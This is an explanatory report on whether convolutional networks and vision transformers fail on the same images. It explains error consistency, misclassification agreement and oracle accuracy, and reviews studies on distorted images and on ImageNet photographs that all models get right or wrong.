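# Do convolutional networks and vision transformers make the same errors? Agreement across architectures as evidence of shared failure modes

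## Errors, failure modes and how agreement is measured

Image classification is the task of giving a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Today this is done by neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Networks with different designs reach similar accuracy, and researchers have asked whether they also fail on the same pictures. This matters when someone combines several models or uses one to check another, because five networks that give the same answer count as five independent opinions only if their errors are independent.

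Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that crowd workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes an annual competition that used these images from 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. The competition used a subset of 1,000 categories, now usually called ImageNet-1K, with about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers usually measure accuracy on the validation images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did so for most of its experiments.

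A classifier scores each of the 1,000 categories and predicts the one with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction matches the label. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and that the organisers then retired the classification track.

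In this report, an error is an answer that differs from the label, even when the label is wrong. A failure mode is a recurring cause or pattern behind errors, such as reliance on the background, and can rarely be identified from a single error.

### How the architectures process a picture

A convolutional network (CNN) runs small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole picture. At each position the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, so one filter may respond to vertical edges and another to patches of green. The output is a map of where the pattern occurs, and the next layer runs its own filters over such maps. In ResNet, the CNN that won the 2015 ImageNet competition, the first filters cover 7×7 pixels and most later ones cover 3×3 cells of the preceding map. The maps shrink from stage to stage, so a cell deep in the network summarises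 a large part of the picture. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together (locality) and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so moving an object moves the response with it (translation equivariance).

The vision transformer (ViT) drops most of the image-specific structure built into convolutional networks. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to image patches instead of words. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and puts one extra item at the start of the sequence, whose final state is used to predict the label. In each layer, self-attention computes how much weight every patch should give to every other patch and mixes their information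 in those proportions, so a patch in the top left corner can draw on one in the bottom right from the first layer onward. Apart from the division into patches, almost nothing in the network reflects that images are two-dimensional, so it has to learn spatial relations from the training data.

That freedom means ViTs need more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet-1K alone without strong regularisation, the models scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. After pre-training on about 300 million images, their largest ViT reached 88.55% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet pre-trained on the same data.

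A hybrid combines convolution and attention. An early version, in the same work, used the feature maps of a ResNet as the transformer's input instead of raw patches. *MaxViT* (Tu, Talebi and colleagues, 2022) combined the two in every block of the network. Each block first applies a convolution, then attention inside windows of 7×7 cells, then attention among cells on a sparse 7×7 grid that spans the whole picture. Every stage therefore combines local and distant information, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the picture. With full attention, it grows with the square of the number of patches.

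Some well-known models have features of both families. Swin is a transformer, but it computes attention only within local windows of 7×7 patches (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Swin Transformer*). The windows shift from one layer to the next so that information can cross their edges, and the network merges neighbouring patches as it gets deeper, which gives it stages like a CNN's. Tu and colleagues list Swin among the ViTs in their tables but elsewhere class it as an implicit hybrid.

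ConvNeXt approaches the border from the other side. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started from a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step toward Swin's design without ever adding attention. Their first step left the architecture alone. They trained the old network with a recipe close to the one for transformers (300 passes through the data instead of 90, a newer optimiser, heavier alteration of the training images), and its top-1 accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Then came changes to the design:

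- moving more of the layers into the third stage (79.4%)
- cutting the picture into 4×4 patches at the entrance (79.5%)
- filters that each handle a single channel, in a wider network (80.5%)
- 7×7 filters, together with a rearranged block (80.6%)
- fewer activation and normalisation layers (81.4%, slightly above the Swin model of the same size)

About half of the 5.3-point gain came from the training recipe. Comparing a ResNet that uses its original training with a recent transformer therefore varies both architecture and training recipe, so attention is only one possible reason for any difference in their errors.

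### Why different designs might fail differently

There is good reason to expect convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs) to make different errors. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the internal activations of ResNets and ViTs using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the top third of the ViT had no close counterpart in the ResNet. They traced part of the difference to the range of attention. Early ViT layers contain both short-range and long-range attention, whereas early ResNet layers can only combine neighbouring pixels. When they kept only the short-range part of the first ViT layer, its features most resembled a ResNet's, and the resemblance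 fell steadily as they included longer ranges. A network that can use the whole image from its first layer could plausibly misclassify different images than one that builds up from local detail.

Models with different features can still produce similar results. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares CNNs and ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K on contour integration, the joining of separate fragments into one outline. The CNNs averaged 32.49% and the ViTs 31.24%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

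Average accuracy does not show whether two models make the same errors. In the tables of Tu and colleagues, a ConvNeXt and a Swin, each with 50 million weights, score 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet-1K, which is about 8,450 and 8,500 errors on the 50,000 validation images. With these accuracies, the two sets of errors could be almost identical or have no image in common.

### Same images, same wrong answer, same reason

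Two models can make the same errors in three different senses: they can fail on the same images, give the same wrong answer when both fail, or fail for the same reason.

Two models might both misclassify a photograph of a husky in the snow. If one answers "timber wolf" and the other "Arctic fox", they share an error, though their wrong answers differ. If both answer "timber wolf", their wrong answers also match, but one may have relied on the snow and the other on the grey fur. Comparing the models' answers with the labels can show whether they fail on the same images and whether they give the same wrong answers, but not why they fail.

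### Error consistency

Accurate models often agree by chance, so counting how often two models are both right or both wrong does not by itself show whether they fail on the same images. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors will both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. At 50% accuracy, they would agree on 50%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a statistic that social scientists and physicians use to compare human raters, Cohen's kappa. They named the result error consistency:

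κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share we would expect if the models made their errors independently. For models with accuracies p1 and p2, it is p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of 1,000 images. Each makes 200 errors, and 120 of the images are errors for both.

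| | Observed | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 640 |
| Only one right | 160 | 320 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 40 |
| Agreement (both right or both wrong) | 840 (0.84) | 680 (0.68) |

The observed agreement exceeds the expected agreement by 0.16. The largest possible excess is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, so κ = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models have the same accuracy, κ equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap, if it answered independently the rest of the time. In the example, if the second model copies the first on half of the images, it inherits 100 of the first model's 200 errors. On the other 100, it answers independently and is wrong 20% of the time, which adds 20 shared errors, for a total of 120. The copying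 is hypothetical, but it shows that a κ of 0.5 here means three times as many joint errors as chance would give.

κ would be 1 if all 200 errors coincided, 0 if 40 did, and −0.25 if none did. The last value is negative because the models would share fewer errors than independent models would. κ is noisy on small sets of images and harder to interpret when the models' accuracies differ.

κ does not measure whether two models give the same wrong answer, so the 120 joint errors in the example count as agreement whether the wrong labels match on all of them or on none. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and another about confidence. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 49% and 51% to the two options in a question, and another assigns 51% and 49%. Their predictions are almost indistinguishable, yet one counts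 as right and the other as wrong. The paper therefore introduces a variant of κ for language models that compares the full probabilities. Most work on image classifiers still uses the simpler measure.

### Misclassification agreement

To find out whether two models make the same mistake, rather than just fail on the same image, one has to look only at the images both get wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may just have met a hard one, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous.

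Misclassification agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Xu and colleagues correct it for chance with the same formula as before, applied only to the joint errors. The observed agreement is the share of joint errors where the two answers match. To calculate the expected agreement, they multiply the share of joint errors that one model assigns to each class by the share that the other model assigns to it, then add up the products.

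In the 1,000-image example, suppose there are ten classes and each model spreads its answers on the 120 joint errors evenly across them. By chance, the answers would match on 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 of these images, or 12. If they match on 66, the raw share is 0.55 and the chance-corrected value is (0.55 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.5.

The measure excludes every image that at least one model gets right, so it does not show how common joint errors are. Two excellent models with only three joint errors in 1,000 images could get a perfect score if their wrong answers matched on all three. The measure is useless in a task with only two classes, because two wrong answers always match.

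Neither measure can replace the other. When Xu and colleagues computed both for many pairs of models and humans on distorted pictures, they found numerous pairs with high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on pictures so degraded that both members of the pair did badly. They suspect that κ is high in these cases because the set has too few images that one member can recognise and the other cannot. Low κ with high misclassification agreement appeared mostly among accurate pairs, which make few joint errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same collection of distorted pictures, found that under mild distortion several models matched humans' wrong answers almost as often as other humans did. Measured by κ, however, humans still agreed less with models than with each other.

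### Oracle accuracy

κ and misclassification agreement, as defined here, compare models two at a time. For a larger group, a simple summary is oracle accuracy, the share of images that at least one member gets right. It equals 1 minus the share that all of them get wrong. In the example it is 88%, since 120 of the 1,000 images defeat both models. Independent errors would have given 96%, so the overlap costs the pair eight points.

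Oracle accuracy is named after an imaginary judge who always knows which member of an ensemble to believe. Real ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models into one answer, have no such judge, and their accuracy can be much lower. In *Discriminating Similar Languages* (2016), 22 systems classified texts written in closely related languages and dialects. The best single system was right on 95.54% of the texts and a vote among all 22 on 96.04%. Oracle accuracy was 99.83%, meaning that at least one system was right on nearly every text, but the vote achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the best system.

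Oracle accuracy also makes large groups of models look better than they are. Adding a model can never lower it, however bad the model is, and lucky guesses count in full, a problem that *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) raises for text classifiers. Random guessing in that language task is right one time in fourteen, so 22 independent random guessers would together reach an oracle accuracy of about 80%. Luck matters much less with 1,000 categories. Oracle accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure on the images that every model gets wrong. The models may give many different answers, which would at least warn a user, or they may all give the same wrong one.

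### From similar errors to a similar strategy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced κ to investigate whether two systems use the same strategy, meaning the same algorithm. They argue that similar errors are necessary for this but not sufficient. Two systems that worked in the same way would have difficulty with the same images, so a κ near zero is evidence against a common strategy. But a high κ does not prove a common strategy. They illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always produce the same result, so comparing their outputs could not tell them apart.

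Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that if two networks give different outputs, their internal activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs don't show that the activations are similar, because different activations can lead to the same answer. Models with little else in common can also make the same errors when the object in an image is tiny, blurred or half hidden.

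Shared errors are some evidence that two models process images in similar ways. Within single datasets, Xu and colleagues found that pairs of models with similar errors also tended to have similar internal activations, and the correlations were mostly strong. But error similarity did not clearly separate the architectures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, CKA, which compares activations, placed CNNs closer to one another than to ViTs, while κ and misclassification agreement for CNN pairs overlapped considerably with those for mixed pairs. If both models label a husky in snow as a wolf, their predictions on that image don't show whether each relied on the snow or the fur. A researcher has to test this, for instance by putting the dog on grass and checking which model's prediction changes.

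## CNNs and transformers on distorted images

Good classifiers make few errors to compare on ordinary photographs, so researchers distort the images until the classifiers fail often, then check whether different classifiers fail on the same images. Distorted images are usually out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, meaning they differ systematically from its training images. Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the University of Tübingen, who showed the same distorted images to networks and people.

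### Sixteen CNNs and ten people

When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency (κ) in 2020, they tried it on sixteen CNNs and ten human observers. The networks ranged from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to a DenseNet with 201 layers, and all of them had learned from ImageNet. People and networks classified the same three sets of pictures:

- 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another (a cat with the skin of an elephant, say), and where only the shape counts as the right answer
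- 160 edge images, which look like line drawings
- 160 silhouettes, in which solid black fills the outline of the object

Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the observer then picked one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks classify images into 1,000 finer ImageNet classes, so the researchers averaged each network's probabilities over all the classes within an everyday category (every breed of dog, for instance) and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

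People did far better than the networks. The individual accuracies in the paper give these averages:

| Images | Ten people | Sixteen CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% |
| Edges | 87% | 23% |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% |

In all three experiments, the CNNs agreed with one another more than the people did. The highest κ between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. Networks from the same family agreed somewhat more on average, but agreement was high across families too.

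Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system. On the cue-conflict images, its κ with an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.711, while pairs of people averaged 0.331. Both networks had a κ of only about 0.07 with people. AlexNet, the oldest network in the comparison, scored slightly higher, at 0.08.

The researchers concluded that the CNNs probably use fairly similar strategies, which differ from those of people. They also warned that an ensemble of such networks may gain less than its builders hope, since ensembles benefit when their members make independent errors. But all sixteen networks were CNNs trained on the same photographs, so the experiment could not show whether the convolutions or the photographs produced the agreement.

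### Adding vision transformers

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of images. Ninety people contributed 85,120 trials. Five of the models were ViTs, and most of the others were CNNs trained in various ways. The new image sets included 800 sketches, 800 stylized images (photographs repainted in the style of a painting) and images altered by twelve distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation.

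On the sketches, most models, both CNNs and ViTs, made highly similar errors and formed one large cluster. People formed a separate cluster. A few models trained on far more data fell between the two, including CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures.

To find out what drives the similarity, the researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks. VGG-16 is an older CNN with a different layout, and ViT-S is a small vision transformer. Another ResNet-50 was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the textures of random paintings replace the original ones. BagNet-9 is a CNN that adds up evidence from 9×9-pixel patches, regardless of how they fit together. The table gives the κ of each with the ordinary ResNet-50.

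| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The ViT shares many errors with the ResNet even though it has no standard convolutional layers. On four of the five image types, its agreement with the ResNet is 0.21 to 0.34 higher than that of the ResNet trained on stylized images. On silhouettes, the difference almost disappears (0.68 against 0.67). A silhouette has no texture inside its outline, so a network that learned to use texture and one that learned to do without it may have the same information available, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

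Architecture still makes some difference. VGG-16 agrees with the ResNet more than the ViT does on every image type, by 0.03 on silhouettes and as much as 0.27 on edges. A team that wants varied errors would therefore gain more from adding a ViT to a ResNet than from adding another CNN, at least on these images, but it would usually gain even more from retraining the same ResNet on altered pictures.

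Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar errors because they exploit the same shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in one dataset but are not what the label is about. Any sufficiently flexible network can learn a shortcut that is present in the training images, whether it uses convolution or attention. If so, changing the training data should reduce agreement more than changing the architecture, and a ResNet should agree more with a flexible ViT than with the heavily restricted BagNet-9. The table mostly supports both predictions, though the support is weak for the first on silhouettes and for the second on cue-conflict images (0.48 for the ViT against 0.44 for BagNet-9). The researchers acknowledge that the hypothesis may be wrong.

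The comparison has two other weaknesses. It does not include a pair of ResNet-50s trained separately on the same photographs, which would show how much agreement to expect when neither data nor architecture changes. Also, the ResNet trained on stylized images was probably far more accurate on the stylized test than the ordinary one, because its training images were much like the test images. A large difference in accuracy lowers κ by itself, so the value of 0.09 may overstate how differently the two networks work.

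### Are a transformer's errors more like a person's?

Even if ViTs and CNNs share many errors, one may be closer to people than the other. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared four ViTs and one ResNet with people on cue-conflict images. All five networks were trained on the same two versions of ImageNet, so differences in training data do not explain the results.

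By κ, the ViTs were closer to people than the ResNet was. Since κ ignores which wrong answer a system gives, the researchers added two measures that compare how errors are distributed. One records how each system's errors divide among the 16 true categories, for example how many of them are on pictures of bears. The other is finer and records how they divide among the 240 possible confusions (16 true categories times 15 wrong answers), such as a bear mistaken for a dog. In both cases, they then calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two systems' distributions p and q:

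JS(p, q) = √[(D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) / 2]

Here m is the average of the two distributions, and D(p‖m) is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) over all categories or confusions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical. Unlike κ and misclassification agreement, it compares totals, so two systems could have a distance of 0 even if they never fail on the same image.

The ViTs were closer to people in which categories they got wrong, but the ResNet was closer in what it mistook those categories for. Tuli and colleagues trace part of the ViTs' advantage to shape bias, the share of answers that match an image's shape among those that match either its shape or its texture. People mostly go by shape, and the ViTs did so more than the ResNet. But shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue, which make up most of the confusions.

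A further experiment is evidence against shape bias as a full explanation. When the researchers continued training one ViT and the ResNet on rotated, blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered photographs, both networks relied more on shape. But the ResNet's errors became less like people's, both by κ and in the confusions, while the ViT's did not change significantly. The study used a single ResNet and one type of image, so it can't settle which architecture is more human-like, but it shows that the answer depends on the measure.

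In their larger comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found at most a small advantage for transformers. Averaged over the 17 image sets, three ViTs had a κ of about 0.22 with people, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ResNet-152. The advantage for transformers was significant in a regression over all 52 models (p = 0.02), but the effect of a larger training set was much clearer (p < 0.001).

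### How unequal accuracy limits κ

κ corrects for chance agreement but still depends on accuracy, because two systems that make different numbers of errors can't make all the same errors.

Suppose one classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 images and another on 750. Their errors overlap as much as possible if all 50 errors of the better classifier are among the 250 errors of the weaker one. They are then both right on 750 images and both wrong on 50, for an observed agreement of 0.80. Independent errors would give 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725, so the highest possible κ is

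(0.80 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) ≈ 0.27

The κ of 0.27 here is the maximum possible given the two accuracies, though that value would normally suggest a weak resemblance. Geirhos and colleagues showed, when they introduced the measure, that observed agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. If one classifier makes no errors and the other makes some, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy.

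Klein and colleagues extend their copying interpretation to this case. When the accuracies differ, κ is the share of copied responses multiplied by a correction factor:

f = [1 − p1² − (1 − p1)²] / [1 − p1·p2 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)]

In this formula, p1 is the accuracy of the classifier whose responses are copied, and p2 is the accuracy of the classifier that copies them. In the example, the weaker classifier could copy 79% of its responses from the better one and be wrong on all the rest. The factor would then be 0.095 / 0.275, or about 0.35, and κ would be only 0.27. The factor equals 1 whenever the copied classifier is right exactly half the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend that comparisons of several models with people use images that people classify correctly about half the time.

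For a person and a CNN with the average accuracies in the 2020 study, the highest possible κ is about 0.12 on cue-conflict images, less than 0.1 on edges and about 0.42 on silhouettes. ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 with people on cue-conflict images is more than half of that maximum. The networks were right on 18% of these images and people on 78%, so they clearly behaved differently, but the low κ adds little to what the accuracies show. The cap on κ has less effect on the high agreement among the CNNs, because most of them had similar accuracies.

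Pairs of people also tend to have similar accuracies, so their κ can be higher than that of a person and a model. This probably explains part of the gap between human-human and human-model agreement. It may also help explain an odd result from 2021. The most accurate of the 52 models, a CNN called Noisy Student, classified 83% of the distorted images correctly but had a lower κ with people (0.17) than the much less accurate ResNet-18 (0.20). Being right where people fail lowers a model's κ with them, whatever strategy the model uses.

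Geirhos and colleagues also found in 2021 that a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly on the five image sets where people were more accurate than the models (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue-conflict images and blurred images). They interpreted this as a sign that more robust models make more human-like errors. That may well be true, but the maximum possible κ also rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people, which would produce some of this pattern even if the model's strategy stayed the same.

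### How precise the published values are

κ also varies by chance, because a different selection of images would have given a somewhat different value. To estimate how much, Klein and colleagues use a bootstrap. From an experiment with 400 images, they draw 400 at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They calculate κ for this new set, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

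These ranges are wide. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and wider for classifiers that were almost always right or almost always wrong. A single condition in the 2021 data, such as one level of noise, contains 160 to 640 images.

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the 2021 ranking of 52 models by their κ with people and found that every model's interval overlapped its neighbours' intervals. Many of the differences between models were not statistically significant, including those as small as the gap between the ViTs (0.22) and ResNet-50 (0.21). The order as a whole was more stable. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 across the bootstrap samples, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than any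 model agrees with them, also held.

They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, partly using κ. A ViT trained with CLIP's method came first for agreement with people, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. For future experiments, they recommend collecting at least 1,000 trials per classifier, aiming for an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%, and always reporting intervals.

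The comparison of ResNet-50 with four other networks needs the same scrutiny. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images. If it is 0.2 at 400 images, it is about 0.3 for the 160 edge images or silhouettes, 0.14 for the 800 sketches and 0.11 for the 1,280 cue-conflict images. By this rough standard:

- On silhouettes, the difference between the ViT and the ResNet trained on stylized images (0.68 against 0.67) means nothing.
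- The ViT's lead over BagNet-9 could be noise on edges (0.41 against 0.32) and on cue-conflict images (0.48 against 0.44).
- On the other four image types, the ViT's lead over the ResNet trained on stylized images (0.21 to 0.34) is probably too large to be noise.

The finding that training data can matter more than architecture therefore still holds, but for one particular set of networks. The bootstrap resamples images, not networks, so it can't measure how much κ would change if someone retrained the same ViT and ResNet.

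### Newer distortions and a scale of difficulty

These experiments used distortions unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet, but many current models learn from billions of web pictures, where blur, noise and compression damage are common. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are unlikely to appear in such models' training data. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with geometric shapes. The study tested 58 vision models, including ViTs and ConvNeXts, and collected 11,400 trials from 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, whereas people had clearly outperformed the ImageNet-trained CNNs of 2020.

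Accuracy also varies more between models on the new images. Among nine models trained on the same collection of web pictures, the standard deviation was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on older sets of this kind. This spread helps rank models by accuracy, but it makes κ harder to interpret because the cap on κ will be low for many pairs of models.

A distortion can also be mild at one setting and make the picture unrecognisable at another, so an average over all settings mixes very different tasks. Xu and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by sorting the Tübingen pictures by how hard people find them. For each type and strength of distortion, they converted people's accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), then subtracted the mean of this value for undistorted pictures and divided by its standard deviation. The mean was 2.14 and the standard deviation 0.28, so a distortion that lowers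 people's accuracy to 50% gets a score of (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6.

A statistical clustering method then divided the scores into four groups: almost undistorted, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. The researchers left the last group out of the comparison between models and people because two systems that are both guessing share no meaningful pattern of errors.

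The study tested 31 models and measured each one's closeness to people as the average of κ and misclassification agreement, divided by the corresponding value between people. CNNs were closer to people than ViTs were on moderately hard images, but ViTs were closer on very hard ones (p < 0.01 for both differences). The paper's introduction states the reverse, but its abstract and detailed results give the order reported here. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images together with text, ranked high at both difficulty levels.

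Under moderate distortion, ViTs had a higher κ with people than CNNs did only on blurred images. The reversal comes from severe blur or noise, under which the CNNs' κ with people fell almost to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that CNNs depend more on fine texture, which mild distortion leaves partly intact and severe distortion destroys, and that ViTs can still use the coarse information that remains.

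Differences in accuracy may explain some of the reversal. ViTs were often more accurate than the other models under easy conditions, and a model that outperforms people has a lower maximum κ with them. A CNN that recognises almost nothing under heavy blur also has a low maximum κ, because it is much less accurate than people. Misclassification agreement avoids this problem because it is calculated only from images that both the model and people get wrong. CNNs also scored very low on this measure when the images were very hard, but a network that is close to guessing would score low on both measures.

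The study's nine "ViT" models also include a hybrid, MaxViT, and a convolutional network, EfficientNet, which was trained on more data than the others. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence about attention than it would be if all nine were pure transformers.

In the study, the way agreement with people varied across distortions was more similar among models from the same broad architectural family than among models from different families. This effect was about four times as large on very hard images as on moderately hard ones. Xu and colleagues could not say whether architecture or training causes it. The versions of CLIP that process images with a CNN provide some evidence for architecture. Like ordinary CNNs, they were closer to people on moderately hard images than on very hard ones, despite their very different training.

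## ImageNet photographs that every model gets right or wrong

Networks make far fewer errors on ordinary photographs than on distorted ones, but those errors also overlap heavily. ImageNet has a large share of images that every model classifies correctly and a smaller share that every model misclassifies. Two networks can therefore have a high error consistency (κ) because the same images are easy or hard for both, even if the networks have little else in common.

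### Sixty-six models compared in pairs

Researchers had tested new models on the same ImageNet images for years, and each test gave another model the chance to score well by luck. But when another group collected new test images in the same way, the models with the best old scores still did best. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suspected that this happened because the models were too similar for luck to affect their scores very differently.

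One study compared 66 ImageNet models, including AlexNet and versions of VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet. The collection predates vision transformers. Agreement averaged 0.85 across all 2,145 pairs, whereas independent errors would have given 0.62. Putting these two averages into the formula for κ gives about 0.6.

All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. Their average accuracy was 75.6%. If each model had that accuracy and made errors independently, all 66 would be right on only about one image in a hundred million.

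The overlap is just as large on an easier task. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the researchers took 20 random networks from an automated search for good designs. The networks were right on 96.8% of the pictures on average, and pairs agreed on 97.5%. Networks this accurate would agree on 93.8% by chance, so κ is about 0.6, as it is for ImageNet, where raw agreement is only 85%.

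This similarity lets researchers test more models on the benchmark before the measured accuracies become unreliable. Under a standard statistical bound, they can test about 257,000 models on 50,000 images and be 95% sure that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of its true value. Accounting for the observed similarity raises that number about fourfold.

All 66 models were wrong on the same 4.7% of the images, which is too many for a simple account of the agreement that Mania and colleagues also considered. In that account, every model gets the easy images right and the models make independent errors on the rest. To match the average accuracy and the agreement of 0.85, about 65% of the images would have to be easy, and each model would have to fail on about 69% of the others. All 66 models would then almost never fail on the same image. Any account based on difficulty needs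 a group of very hard images as well as a group of easy ones. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that errors on the harder images are not independent, but they left open why the models are so similar.

### Networks learn images in a similar order

The way networks learn may partly explain why every model gets some photographs right and others wrong. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each from a different random starting point, and recorded which images each copy classified correctly after every pass through the training data. After only a few passes, nearly all the copies were right about most images or nearly all were wrong, whereas if they had learned independently, a typical image would have been right for some copies and wrong for others. As training continued, images that nearly all the copies had misclassified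 became images that nearly all classified correctly.

To compare architectures, the researchers gave each image an accessibility score, which is the share of networks that classify it correctly, averaged over the whole of training. Images that networks learn early score high. These are the correlations between the scores from different groups of networks, calculated on ImageNet's training images:

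| Groups compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | 0.87 |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned images in a similar order, even though their final top-1 errors were very different, at 45% and 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, and then harder ones. Networks trained on separate random parts of a training set also learned the test images in almost the same order, so the order does not depend on training on exactly the same examples.

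The common order disappeared in some artificial tasks. When 100 networks learned to sort striped patches by orientation and colour, they learned the patches in different orders. Networks trained on real photographs of small mammals with randomly shuffled labels could still memorise the labels, but each did so in its own order. An image's difficulty therefore depends on its label and the other images in the dataset, as well as on the image itself.

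Which images are easy or hard also seems to depend on the kind of learner. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated only weakly with that of CNNs (r = 0.35). AdaBoost was much less accurate on raw pixels, which could explain the low correlation. But giving it features from a trained CNN raised its accuracy sharply, and the correlation fell to 0.05. So at least some of what makes an image easy or hard for CNNs is specific to how neural networks learn. The study included no ViTs, so it didn't test whether they follow the same order.

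### Trivial and impossible images

*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a network's design matters by training thirteen variants under controlled conditions. Some had a different architecture, while one differed only in hardware randomness. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training.

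κ was near 0.7 in both cases. Two networks with different architectures agreed about as much as two networks that were meant to be identical. The 2021 comparison of ResNet-50 with other networks on distorted images lacked a baseline of this kind. On ordinary photographs, at least for these variants, changing the architecture made little difference beyond what retraining alone would produce.

All thirteen variants were right on the same 48.2% of the validation images and wrong on the same 14.3%. Meding and colleagues call images of the first kind trivial and those of the second kind impossible. Only the remaining 37.5% could reveal any difference between the models.

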